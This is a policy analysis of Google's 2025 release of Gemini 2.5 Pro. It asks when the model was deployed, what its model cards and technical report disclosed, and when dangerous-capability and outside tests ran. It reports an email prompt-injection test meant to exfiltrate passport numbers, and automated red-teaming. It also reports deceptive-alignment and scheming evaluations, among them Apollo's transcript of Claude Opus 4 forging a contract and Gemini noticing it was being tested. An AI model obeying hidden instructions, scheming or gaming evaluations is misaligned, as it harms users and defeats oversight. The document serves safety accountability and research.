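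Both definitions exclude use only inside the company, perhaps wrongly. Two of the four risk areas in Google's framework, the acceleration of AI research and AI systems undermining human control, can arise without any outside users, so a test based on public access would miss them. The Seoul text partly avoids this problem because it commits companies to assess risks across a model's whole lifecycle, not only at deployment.

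### What matters to risk

These cases suggest asking what a release changes in practice, whatever the company calls it.

The number of users matters because rare failures become likely when millions of people use a model, and because a larger public contains more people with bad intentions. But for the most severe kinds of misuse, one skilled person may be enough, so it also matters whether the developer knows who the users are. Google chose Deep Think's first testers but not the users of 2.5 Pro.

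Consent matters too, but a warning to users gets only limited consent from them and none from bystanders. Google told app users that the model could behave unexpectedly and make mistakes. That might stop someone from trusting a wrong answer, but it didn't tell users what Google's safety tests had found. Users can hardly accept a risk that nobody has described to them, which is a reason to publish the model card sooner when a model is experimental.

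The limit of 25 requests a day would have hindered anyone trying to automate an attack. By comparison, a developer in the top paid tier, at 2,000 requests a minute, could send about 2.9 million a day. The limit therefore supports the claim that the "experimental" stage was safer. But it protected against heavy automated use only until 4 April, twelve days before Google published the first model card. The card also lists safety filters among Google's protections, but does not tie them to a release stage.

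Google's best argument is that the release was reversible. Google ran the model on its own computers and could replace or withdraw it, as it did in May and June, whereas a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. But Google had the same control over the stable version, so reversibility does not distinguish the experimental stage either. Withdrawing a model also cannot undo harm it has already helped to cause.

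Whether a model can hurt someone depends little on its stage name, the promise of technical support or the guarantee that it will not change, though these matter to a business deciding whether to build on it. Google had deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 29 March at the latest, judging by who could use it and what they could do with it. The better date is 25 March, because any developer could already use it for free and any subscriber could select it in the app. Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, Google therefore had to assess the model's risks before that day.

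## What the successive model cards disclosed

Google may have had to assess Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, but outsiders can judge that assessment only from what it published afterwards. Google published a first model card on 16 April, a longer edition on 28 April, a revision on 9 May and the technical report on 17 June. The safety coverage grew from about two pages in the first card to about 20 in the June report. But Google also revised its tests between editions, so the figures often differ from one edition to the next, even for the same model.

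| Subject | Card of 16 April | Card of 28 April, as revised on 9 May | Technical report of 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types of data and filtering; no amounts or named sources | The same | Adds tests of how much training text the models repeat |
| Benchmarks | March model against five rivals | March model and May preview against five rivals | Stable model against rivals and older Gemini models |
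| Content safety | Five changes relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Five changes for each of two versions; a list of forbidden content | Five changes for the stable version; findings on bias, without figures |
| Red teaming | Listed, without results | Listed, without results | Success rates of automated attacks |
| Dangerous capabilities | Listed, without results | Ten pages of definitions, tests and results | Updated results |
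| Outside testers | No mention | A mention, without names or results | Findings by subject, without names |

### The first card

PauseAI's timeline of the affair, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, explains "model card" as another term for a safety report. That describes the April card poorly, since most of its seven numbered pages are not about safety.

Google disclosed little about the training data. It said it trained the model on a large and diverse collection of public web documents, code, images, audio and video, and then on sample instructions with responses, people's preferences and data about using tools. It also said it had removed duplicates and filtered the material for quality and safety, but it did not give amounts, name any sources or explain what the safety filter removed.

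The benchmark section was the most informative. Google explained how many attempts each model had and which rival scores the rivals had reported themselves. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it disclosed that it had sampled several attempts at each repair and had the model rate them. A careful reader of the April card could therefore have discounted the March model's 63.8%. In a later edition of the technical report, the Gemini Team reported that the stable version scored 59.6% with a single attempt and 67.2% with several.

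Google wrote that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models", such as making things up and reasoning badly about causes. This would be true of any large language model, so users learned little from it about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The first card listed "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among Google's types of tests and linked to the framework, so the common complaint that it did not mention the framework is wrong. But Google gave no results for those evaluations, or for the red teaming by human specialists and automated systems that it also listed. For its assurance evaluations, which are run by staff outside the development team, Google reported "low violation rates" and an improvement on Gemini 1.5, but did not give the rates.

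The card's only safety figures were five changes relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Automated tests measured how often the model broke Google's content rules in text, in several languages and when responding to images, as well as its tone when refusing and its ability to follow instructions safely. The two main safety limitations Google named were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and that its refusals could sound "preachy". Both are faults of excessive caution, and the card did not say where the model might give dangerous help.

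### The criticism and Google's reply

Bankston's word "meager" was therefore fair for the safety section, though less so for the benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan reported that, in the same thread on X, he wrote that the documentation told "a troubling story of a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He singled out the missing results of red teaming, which includes trying to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought the late, thin card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release and still had not finished it in mid-April.

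That inference is weaker than the complaint. A company can finish its tests without publishing the results, which was Bankston's other explanation. Google also wrote in the card that it had run a range of evaluations and red-teaming exercises "prior to release". But it gave no dates for individual tests, and without dates or results a reader could not tell which explanation was right.

Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the think tank IAPS, also commented on the card in TechCrunch. IAPS's notice of the article, *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, links his remarks to growing concern about how AI companies disclose risks and answer to the public.

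A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", but gave no argument for the denial. The spokesperson also said that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version of the model was fully available. This acknowledged that there was more to publish, but people already using the model had to wait for it.

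The first card probably met the Seoul best practice on public reporting, at least in form. It fell well short of the White House list because it gave no results for adversarial testing or dangerous capabilities and did not discuss fairness or bias.

Kahn and Nolan found that Meta's card for Llama 4 was, like Google's, short and lacking in detail. But they noted that OpenAI had published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini, models it released on the same day Google's card came out.

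### The longer card

Google's second edition, on 28 April, added the results for dangerous capabilities. The 9 May revision shows most of what that edition contained, because Google marked many of its additions about the new preview version as updates. Some numbers may differ, however, because in May Google also recalculated the March model's results on AI research tasks and replaced its results on deceptive alignment with figures from newer tests.

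The new material lengthened the card from seven numbered pages to 17. For each critical capability level, Google gave the definition, its judgement of whether the model had reached the level, and the tests behind that judgement. It stated many results as counts, such as 4 of 12 hard challenges in one set of hacking tests. Outsiders can understand these counts without knowing how an older model did. Some of the biology and chemistry questions came from benchmarks developed outside Google, so other researchers could at least try to repeat those tests.

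Google also described how it had checked the tests. Its staff and AI tools reviewed samples of the model's actions for technical errors and cheating, and found no errors that they thought would invalidate the results. The first card had lacked this kind of detail. Google mentioned outside testers for the first time, but only to explain that it was leaving their findings on weapons risks out of the card.

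The ordinary safety section became clearer. In April, Google had reported changes in "violations" without explaining what the model was violating. In May it listed six kinds of forbidden content:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation;
- hate speech;
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide;
- harassment;
- sexually explicit content;
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus.

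Under this list, an explicit love scene and instructions for self-harm would both count toward the same violation figure, and Google did not report how many violations of each kind it had found.

The new benchmark table compared the March model with the May preview. The preview scored lower on nine of the 11 benchmarks that Google ran on both, though most of the differences were small. It improved on two coding tests, LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot. Google summarised this as similar performance overall with a significant improvement in code. That summary favours the new version, but Google published all the scores, so readers could see which other results fell, possibly because of the coding gains.

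Google also made two unexplained wording changes in the May card. It removed the words "prior to release" from the sentence about its evaluations and red teaming. It also took the Frontier Safety Framework off its main list of evaluations and described that testing in a separate section. The May card therefore gives less support than the April card to the claim that Google ran all the tests before the launch, though neither change proves when it ran them.

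### The technical report

In June, Google published red-teaming results for the first time. The Gemini Team described an automated process in which some Gemini models try to make another break the rules, and others judge its answers. The attackers use those judgements to improve their next attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the policy on dangerous content at a rate of 24.3%, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

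The attackers were searching for failures, so the 24.3% figure is not the failure rate in ordinary conversations. It also depends on Gemini models being able to attack other Gemini models competently and judge them fairly. Still, it is an absolute rate rather than a change, and neither card had given an absolute rate for content safety.

The team also tested indirect prompt injection, an attack neither card had mentioned, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. In Google's test, a user asks the model to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send the user's private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The team tried three methods of writing the hidden text on 500 simulated cases. The methods succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8% of cases, a clear improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the rates had been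 between about 88% and 99%.

An attack that works more than half the time matters to anyone building an email assistant, and it is the kind of weakness affecting appropriate use that Google had promised the White House it would report. But Google's main documents on the model did not include these figures until 84 days after the release. By then the team had released a separate paper on its defences, but only "recently".

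The June report also covered a bias test, which checked whether the models drew conclusions about people in pictures that the image and prompt did not support. The Gemini 2.5 models did this less than Gemini 1.5, but they did it more often with lighter-skinned people than with darker-skinned people. The team gave no figures. Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal for model cards had centered on results broken down by group. Google published only one such finding for Gemini 2.5 Pro, twelve weeks after the model's release.

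The report added little about where the training data came from, but gave more detail on how much of it the models had memorized. Google took more than 700,000 documents from the training data, gave the models 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and checked whether they reproduced the next 50. The newer Gemini models reproduced long passages much less often than earlier Google models. An automated scan found no personal information in the text they reproduced.

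### Five safety scores that kept changing

The five content-safety figures are the only safety results that Google reported in every one of these documents, so they should be the best evidence of whether the model was becoming safer. The table gives them as changes relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Negative numbers are better in the first three rows, and positive numbers are better in the last two.

| Automated test | March model, April card | March model, May card | May preview, May card | Stable version, June report |
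|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in text | −3.6% | −7.0% | −8.6% | −0.9% |
| Violations in several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% | −1.87% | −3.5% |
| Violations in response to images | −4.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% | +14.8% |

The first two columns of figures compare the same model with the same older one. Yet between the April and May cards, the improvement in text safety nearly doubled, while the improvement on images shrank by about four fifths and the improvement on following instructions by about two thirds. Images had seemed to be the area where violations fell most in April, but were the area where they fell least in May.

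The tests had changed. Google wrote in the May card that it had updated the prompt sets and refined its "autorater", the automated system that grades the answers, to reduce false positives and false negatives. It warned that the new results were "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. It did not specify which of the five tests it had revised. The results of the multilingual and tone tests hardly changed, so it may not have revised those two.

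Improving a faulty test is good practice, and Google was right to add the warning. But the revision also shows that the April figures were not very reliable. If a better grader and new prompts can remove most of a reported improvement, the original number reflected the test at least as much as the model.

The June figures are also hard to compare with those for the May preview, because both the model and the tests had changed. The Gemini Team noted that it had recently updated the two text tests, so the change from −8.6% to −0.9% need not mean that the stable version was less safe. The image result is more worrying. Violations were 1.8% higher than for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and this could be a real decline because the team did not mark that test as updated.

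To explain the losses, the team says it trained the newer models to refuse fewer harmless requests, which can also affect the automated safety scores. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The genuine ones came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction. The large gains in tone and in following instructions fit this account. But outsiders have to trust Google's reviewers, because the team hasn't published the flagged answers or said how many there were.

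### What a relative figure can show

Google described the April and May scores as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which presumably means percentage points. A change of −3.6% could then be a fall from 5% to 1.4%, which would remove nearly three quarters of the violations, or a fall from 40% to 36.4%, which would remove less than a tenth. The April card did not include enough information to tell which.

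If the May preview's violation rate was 8.6 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, the older model's rate on that test must have been at least 8.6%, because a rate cannot fall below zero. The difference does not show whether the preview's own rate was zero or much higher. Google also gave no margins of error or numbers of prompts for these tests, so a change as small as −0.8% might be due to chance.

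Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro, not with its immediate predecessor, 2.0 Pro. Skipping a generation in this way can conceal a decline. In June the team compared two generations of the smaller Flash models with the same Gemini 1.5 model. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 12.7% fewer violations in English text than the 1.5 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.2% fewer, so the newer Flash model did worse than the one it followed. The team attributed part of 2.0 Flash's advantage to its refusing too often. Google did not report these scores for 2.0 Pro, so it is impossible to tell whether 2.5 Pro also did worse than its predecessor.

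Relative figures are still useful within one edition, when the tests are the same. The May card shows that the May preview did better than the March model on four of the five measures and slightly worse in several languages. That would have helped a developer deciding whether to switch, but not someone deciding whether the model was safe enough to use at all.

Capability benchmarks also change, but outsiders can follow the changes. In April, Google reported a LiveCodeBench score of 70.4% for the March model, and a later edition of the technical report lists 74.2% for the stable version. Google gave the dates of the problems it used for each score, and the two periods differ, so readers can see why the scores are not strictly comparable.

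Google withholds the prompts for its assurance evaluations even from the team that builds the model, so that nobody can train the model to pass. That is a legitimate reason to keep the prompts secret, but Google could still publish the rate of violations, the number of prompts and a breakdown by type of content. In June it published rates for its automated attacks without releasing the prompts.

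## Whether dangerous capabilities were assessed before release

Google published its results for dangerous capabilities 34 days after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, but it may have finished the tests before the release. If it did, it delayed publishing results it already had. If it ran them afterwards, it released one of the strongest models in the world before finding out whether the model could, for instance, cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten. Google gave no test dates in its model cards or its technical report, so the evidence is mostly the changing wording of four statements it made between April and June 2025.

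### Google's statements on timing

On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google's "pre-release testing" had included development and assurance evaluations, which largely check everyday behaviour. The spokesperson did not mention tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, but that is weak evidence that Google had not run them. The spokesperson did not present the list as complete, and Google's technical report later discussed assurance evaluations and framework tests under a single heading, so someone at the company might use "assurance evaluations" to mean both.

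The April card is the best evidence in Google's favour. In it, Google listed framework evaluations among those it had conducted "prior to release", which, taken at face value, means it tested for dangerous capabilities before the public got the model. But Google called the model "Preview" in that card, and the paid preview came out on 4 April, so "release" might not mean 25 March, when the public first got access. Listing types of evaluation also doesn't show that Google had finished them all. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) relays Google's position that it does safety testing and red teaming before releases, but that describes its usual practice.

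In the May card, Google dropped the words "prior to release" and gave a different reason for confidence. It wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" critical capability levels. Google would have had little need for that reassurance if it had already tested Gemini 2.5. It wrote nearly the same sentence about the 6 May preview, citing its tests of the March model, and in that case it skipped new tests in three of the four risk areas. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google also relied on the Gemini 2.0 results instead of testing the March model before launch. Google may have been explaining its general method and have tested the model in time anyway.

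In the June technical report, Google explained that it had run its full suite of framework tests because Gemini 2.5 Pro "showed marked improvements across the board" over 2.0 Pro. This explanation doesn't establish when Google ran the tests. But Google knew about the improvements by launch day at the latest, since it published the benchmark scores in its announcement, so it had its reason to run the full suite before the release.

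Google had results in all four risk areas by 28 April. The hacking challenges that produced the most important result were ready at about the time of the launch. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper from March, reports using them on the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash. The published figures on deceptive alignment probably date from after the launch, since they come from the newer tests that Google substituted in May.

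Bankston suggested two explanations in Kahn and Nolan's article: Google had not finished its tests, or it was withholding the results until the full release. The second fits poorly with Google's publication of the results seven weeks before general availability. Criticism might have changed its plans, but Google had already announced in the April card that a report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon. The first explanation fits better, perhaps in a milder form than Bankston intended. Google may have believed that the older model's results justified the release, and tested the new model in the following weeks. It may also have finished the tests and been slow to write them up.

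On this evidence, Google seems somewhat more likely than not to have released the model before completing its framework tests. The April card is evidence against this, and a dated record of the tests could reverse this judgement.

### What the framework required

Google's policy did not require it to test every model before release. In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. In the first version, from May 2024, Google aimed to test whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version has no such numbers, so outsiders cannot work out when the next tests were due.

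Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro only 48 days after 2.0 Pro. Even under the 2024 rule, that gap alone might not have called for new tests, though an increase in compute could have.

The framework also has a gap for experimental releases. If a model reaches a critical capability level, a governance body has to approve the safety case, a structured argument that Google has reduced the risks enough, before "general availability deployment". Google defines this as public deployment intended for production use and without significant restrictions. Read literally, the rule would let Google release such a model to the public as an experiment before that approval. By Google's assessment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level, so the gap did not matter in this case. Google can also put a deployment on hold after an alert, but this protects the public only if Google tests the model before release.

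### The continuity argument

Google's reasoning from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 has three premises, the third of them implicit in the May card:

1. Gemini 2.0 stayed below the alert threshold in every risk area.
2. Google had set each threshold so far below the critical level that no model developed before the next round of tests would close the gap.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro came before that next round and was not an exceptional jump, which would have called for tests of its own.

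If all three are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unlikely to be at a critical level on 25 March, and Google could know this without testing the model. Google could then say that it had assessed the model's risks before the release, even if it had not run any framework tests.

The first premise is hard for outsiders to check because Google has not published its thresholds. The second depends on the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), calls this approximate continuity. The assumption allows for sudden improvements as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

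There is decent evidence for the assumption. Shah and colleagues cite a finding that average scores on broad benchmarks are predictable to within 20 percentage points when computing power grows tenfold. Individual tasks are less predictable, but most reported jumps on them are smaller than 50 points. The team found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to above 90%, and its two examples involved roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. A developer that tests at small enough steps should therefore usually get some warning.

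However, the team makes no assumption about how fast AI progresses over calendar time, and it thinks AI could greatly speed up AI research. A threshold that leaves enough room for three months of progress today might leave too little once research accelerates. Testing "regularly" is therefore safe only if Google ties the schedule to compute and research effort, as it had partly done in 2024. The team also warns that improvements made after the main training run can add capability with relatively little compute. This matters for Gemini 2.5 Pro because a "thinking" model gains much of its ability to reason in steps during those later stages.

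The third premise looks weakest. Shah and colleagues accept a sudden improvement if it is confined to a narrow ability, because the model's other weaknesses would limit what anyone could do with it. But Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains as "across the board". In May, Google said it was doing extra safety tests on Deep Think because "we're defining the frontier", SecurityBrief US reported. It had made a similar claim about 2.5 Pro in March, but released that model the same day.

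In Google's defence, a large improvement can still be continuous. If Google used far more compute and better methods for Gemini 2.5 than for 2.0, the trend might have predicted a big gain. Neither model's card gives compute figures, so outsiders can't tell. But the framework called for testing models that could show an exceptional increase over earlier ones, whether or not the increase was predictable. By June, Google was citing the size of the improvement as its reason for running the full suite, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the model was too ordinary to need it.

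### Cyberattacks

The most important result came from hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find hidden text. Google calls the newer of its two sets the key-skills benchmark. To design it, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They identified seven typical kinds of attack and looked for the stages that required the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They then chose 50 challenges that test the skills needed at those stages. The challenges came from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs, so Gemini was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

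Google rates easy challenges at the level of a college student, medium ones at the level of a graduate student and hard ones at the level of an experienced security professional. The table omits two trivial challenges that only check whether a model can follow instructions.

| Difficulty | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June report |
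|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| All | 9 of 48 | 21 of 48 | 22 of 48 | 27 of 48 |

The first column somewhat exaggerates the progress between generations, because 2.0 Flash was a smaller model than 2.0 Pro. The older models also got only 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge, while the model tested in June got 30 to 50. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, so a score of 6 out of 12 doesn't mean the model succeeds half the time. Still, counting the best of many attempts is sensible in a safety test, since a real attacker can often try again.

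Google judged that the March model had passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift 1 but had not reached the critical level, because it still failed most of the hard challenges. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach that level. It began to test cyber capabilities more often and to speed up its protective measures. In May and June, it wrote that it was still "putting in place" a response plan. By June it reported that no model had reached the critical level in the additional tests, though it described the model's aptitude at the hard challenges as "surprisingly high".

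Google used its older set of challenges only for a different critical level, cyber autonomy 1, which covers models that could make attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper, for instance by fully automating them. The March model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. The June results were almost identical. By then Google considered most of these challenges either too easy or too difficult to show how much its models had improved.

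### AI research

To test whether the model could accelerate AI research, Google used RE-Bench, a public set of seven research-engineering problems that each take a skilled person several hours. One problem is to make a training script run faster without changing the resulting model. Google left out two problems that require internet access. The model starts each problem with a poor but working solution, which scores 0. A good solution written by a person scores 1.

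According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google originally reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.15 on a benchmark from the research organisation METR, based on single attempts, and then recalculated the score to allow several. The 9 May card gives 0.73. Google explained that it had switched to METR's method, but it left in two sentences that no longer matched the score. One put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance, and the other ruled out the lower of the two critical levels for AI research because of the model's "poor median performance".

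In June, Google allowed the model 32 hours in total on each RE-Bench problem, split into either 43 short runs or 16 longer ones, and estimated the best result a user could expect from them. The best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best expert solutions and beat them on two problems. Google nonetheless reported that the model was below the alert threshold, which it had set above human performance because the problems are short and need little background knowledge. That is a reasonable argument, since real research projects last months and depend on knowledge of earlier work. But Google did not disclose the threshold or when it was chosen, so readers can't rule out that Google chose it after seeing the scores.

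### Biological and other weapons

Google's assessment of weapons risks depends mostly on expert judgement. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks on biology and chemistry, and it did better than every earlier Gemini model on all three. Google reasons that a model that can't answer such questions is less likely to be able to help cause severe harm. Low scores would therefore be reassuring, but high scores don't show whether the model could help cause such harm.

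Specialists also used open-ended questions to judge how far the model could help someone through the steps of making a weapon. These questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Google left open-ended assessment of chemical weapons to outside testers. Google concluded that the model might lower some barriers for people with few resources and gave slightly more help than a web search, but did not "consistently or completely" get them through the most difficult stages. It added that Gemini 2.0 could already produce much of the same material.

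AI Lab Watch fairly objects that Google did not compare the model with human experts or say what result would have changed its mind. Google reported that the model had not reached the alert threshold here either, but it is unclear what a threshold means for a qualitative assessment. Google was not unusually secretive by the standards of the time, though. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of such reports, counts Google's among the most detailed of that spring, along with those for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

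### Deceptive alignment

The March model passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of situational awareness, meaning the ability to understand and use details of its own deployment. Google concluded that the model had reached neither of the two critical levels in this area, and reported the same scores in June.

### Whether the safety margin worked

Google predicted that Gemini 2.5 would stay below the critical levels, not the alert thresholds, and by Google's own assessment it did. The cyber alert is what one would expect if the margin between the two worked as intended, since Gemini 2.0 was below the threshold and the next model landed between the threshold and the critical level. The inference would have failed only if Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed both at once.

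But one correct prediction is weak evidence for a method, and it is hard to say how close this one came to failing, because Google has not published how many of the 12 hard challenges a model would have to solve to reach the critical level. If the number were 11, the March model's score of 4 would be well below it, but if it were 7, the June score of 6 would be just below it. Google defines the level by the cost of real attacks, which no test score measures directly. AI Lab Watch considers the cyber scores low enough to suggest that the model was safe, but notes that Google did not explain what would change Google's conclusion.

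Later models offer some support for Google. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the extract from Google's card in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore apparently far enough below the critical level to leave room for later generations. Google may also be applying the critical level more leniently as its models improve, and outsiders can't check this without a published threshold.

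The alert is more awkward for Google if the tests came after the release, because an alert threshold is supposed to give a developer time to prepare. If Google learned of the alert only in April, every user of the Gemini app already had access to the model while Google was drawing up its response plan. The alert would still have indicated what the model could do, but only after people could use it. After the alert, Google could no longer rely on the continuity argument for cyberattacks. It accepted this in May, when it repeated part of the cyber testing on the new preview but none of the tests in the other areas.

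### What users and defenders lacked for 34 days

Network defenders had the most to gain from earlier publication. On 2 April, the day Google told Fortune that a safety report was coming, Google DeepMind (2025) published a post presenting its new cyber evaluation as a way for security experts to decide which defences they needed. The accompanying paper gave results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had solved one hard challenge. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that model unable to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. By then anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, so a security team relying on the paper would have been planning for a much weaker model than the one attackers could use.

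If it had seen the results, such a team might have installed security updates faster or watched more closely for intruders. The difference was probably small, because the March model still failed two thirds of the hard challenges and Google could block misuse on its own servers. The card was also less useful to defenders than the paper. Rodriguez and colleagues had broken down Flash's success rates by skill, from 40% at staying hidden to about 6% at exploiting software flaws, while Google published 2.5 Pro's scores only by difficulty. Defenders could therefore see that the model had improved at hacking, but not which of their defences it threatened most.

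Businesses that wanted to offer Gemini 2.5 Pro as a coding or laboratory assistant also had no way of knowing that it had reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities, or that it gave more detailed answers about dangerous biology than its predecessor. Either fact would have been a reason to add filters or restrict who could use the product. Attackers were at less of a disadvantage because they could learn what the model could do by trying it.

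Outside researchers had no results to check at launch. Google's first published RE-Bench score was about a fifth of the corrected figure, which Google published within 11 days. If Google had published the first score at launch, outsiders could have questioned it while the model was still new.

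## Who outside Google tested the model, and when

If Google had given outside testers Gemini 2.5 Pro early, they could have questioned the company's results before the launch, without waiting for a model card. Google took five months to name any of its outside testers, and then said that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after the public release.

### From no answer to four names

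Before their article of 9 April, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the British institute or to its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute. The spokesperson did not answer this in the statement. They had reason to ask, because Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a forum post from May 2024, called this the only recent public example of a company giving an evaluator access before deployment. The outside groups, which apparently included the institute, got Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro before release, but their access was shallow. The models had their safety training in place, and the groups could not train them further.

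Google did not mention outside testers in the first model card, published on 16 April. It referred to "evaluators who sit outside of the model development team", but these appear to be its own staff. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published the same day, covered tests by Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their users or developers.

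Google first mentioned outside testers on 28 April, according to TIME and PauseAI. In the card's section on weapons, Google wrote that it runs evaluations "internally and via third party external testers", but it reported only the internal ones. The June technical report has a section on outside testing, but Google doesn't name the groups there either.

On 29 August a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the model's outside testers were the UK AI Security Institute and a "diverse group of external experts" that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google added that it had shared the model with the institute only after its release on 25 March. TIME does not report how long after the release the institute received the model, when the other three received it, or what each of those three tested.

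### How the outside groups worked

The June report is the only detailed account of the testing method. Google paid a small number of "civil society and commercial organizations", chosen for their expertise, to test the preview version of 6 May. They had black-box access through AI Studio for "a number of weeks", meaning they could send the model prompts and read its answers but not inspect its inner workings. AI Studio also let them turn the safety filters down or off.

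Google told the outside groups to develop their own methods, independently of its internal tests. Some worked full-time and others part-time. Some probed the model by hand, while others built automated tests and produced figures. They wrote their own reports and gave Google their prompts and the model's responses. Google's experts then rated how severe the outputs were and noted whether any crossed a critical capability level. Google also wrote the public summary of the findings.

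| Area | What the groups did | What Google reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Set goals that required deception, scheming or sabotage | Ability similar to that of other models; too weak for catastrophic harm, though minor harms were possible |
| Cyberattacks | Simulated company networks with realistic flaws and defences | A capable model, markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Hidden instructions in material the model reads | Looked for weaknesses in how the model calls other software | No result |
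| Chemical and biological weapons | Experts played attackers and used the model to plan a mission; the plan received grades for science and logistics | Often accurate and sometimes detailed, but the steps were too general to enable an attacker |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Asked single questions across all stages, then held longer conversations on the riskiest topics | Accurate, but without enough technical detail to act on |
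| Harm to society | Tested responses to harmful requests, mainly on democracy and radicalisation | No result |

These summaries are mostly reassuring but hard to check. Google gave no figures, but some groups had supplied them. For cyberattacks, it compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although outside testers had also covered the newer 2.0 Pro. The group working on radiological and nuclear risks did not assess how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it, the measure Google uses to define its critical level for weapons.

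Turning off a filter does not undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so testers may underestimate what someone could extract by getting around that training. OpenAI later gave its testers more access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of companies, lists a "helpful-only" model without such training and both early and final candidate versions of GPT-5.

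Google wrote that it had chosen "an early version" of Gemini 2.5 Pro for outside testing to "capture early findings". That version, the May preview, came before general availability in June, but the public had already been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks when the preview came out. The outside groups did not test the final version. The difference between versions could matter, because in Google's own tests the model did better on the hacking challenges in June than in May, though extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

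### Which testers, and which version

One of the anonymous groups was probably Apollo Research. Google wrote in June that outside researchers considered the model "not sufficiently capable of causing catastrophic harms on rollouts where it is scheming" (a rollout is one run of a test). Two days later, Apollo's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) quoted the same thirteen words from Apollo's earlier advice to Anthropic about a version of Claude Opus 4.

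Apollo also says in that post that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only after forming its view of the early Opus 4. In one of its Opus transcripts, the model forges a contract dated 29 April 2025. The date may not be exact, because Apollo generates believable dates for its scenarios so that models don't notice they are being tested. But if it is roughly right, Apollo had not yet tested Gemini 2.5 Pro a month after the release.

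Apollo's own account also quotes Gemini 2.5 Pro commenting, during a scenario, that "this appears to be a test", a remark missing from Google's summary. This matters for how far the finding about scheming can be relied on. Such remarks were rare, at under 1% of cases across the models in a superficial check, but Apollo worries that its tests will become less useful as models recognise them.

The mention of outside testers on 28 April is harder to explain, because the only version of 2.5 Pro that Google names in its June account of outside testing is the May preview, which came out eight days after that mention. Google may have been describing its usual practice, which would fit the card's use of the present tense and the earlier outside testing of 2.0 Pro. It may have given the groups the May preview before releasing it to the public. Or outsiders may have already tested the March model,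 which would fit Google's statement in June that outside testing had included "early versions" of 2.5 Pro.

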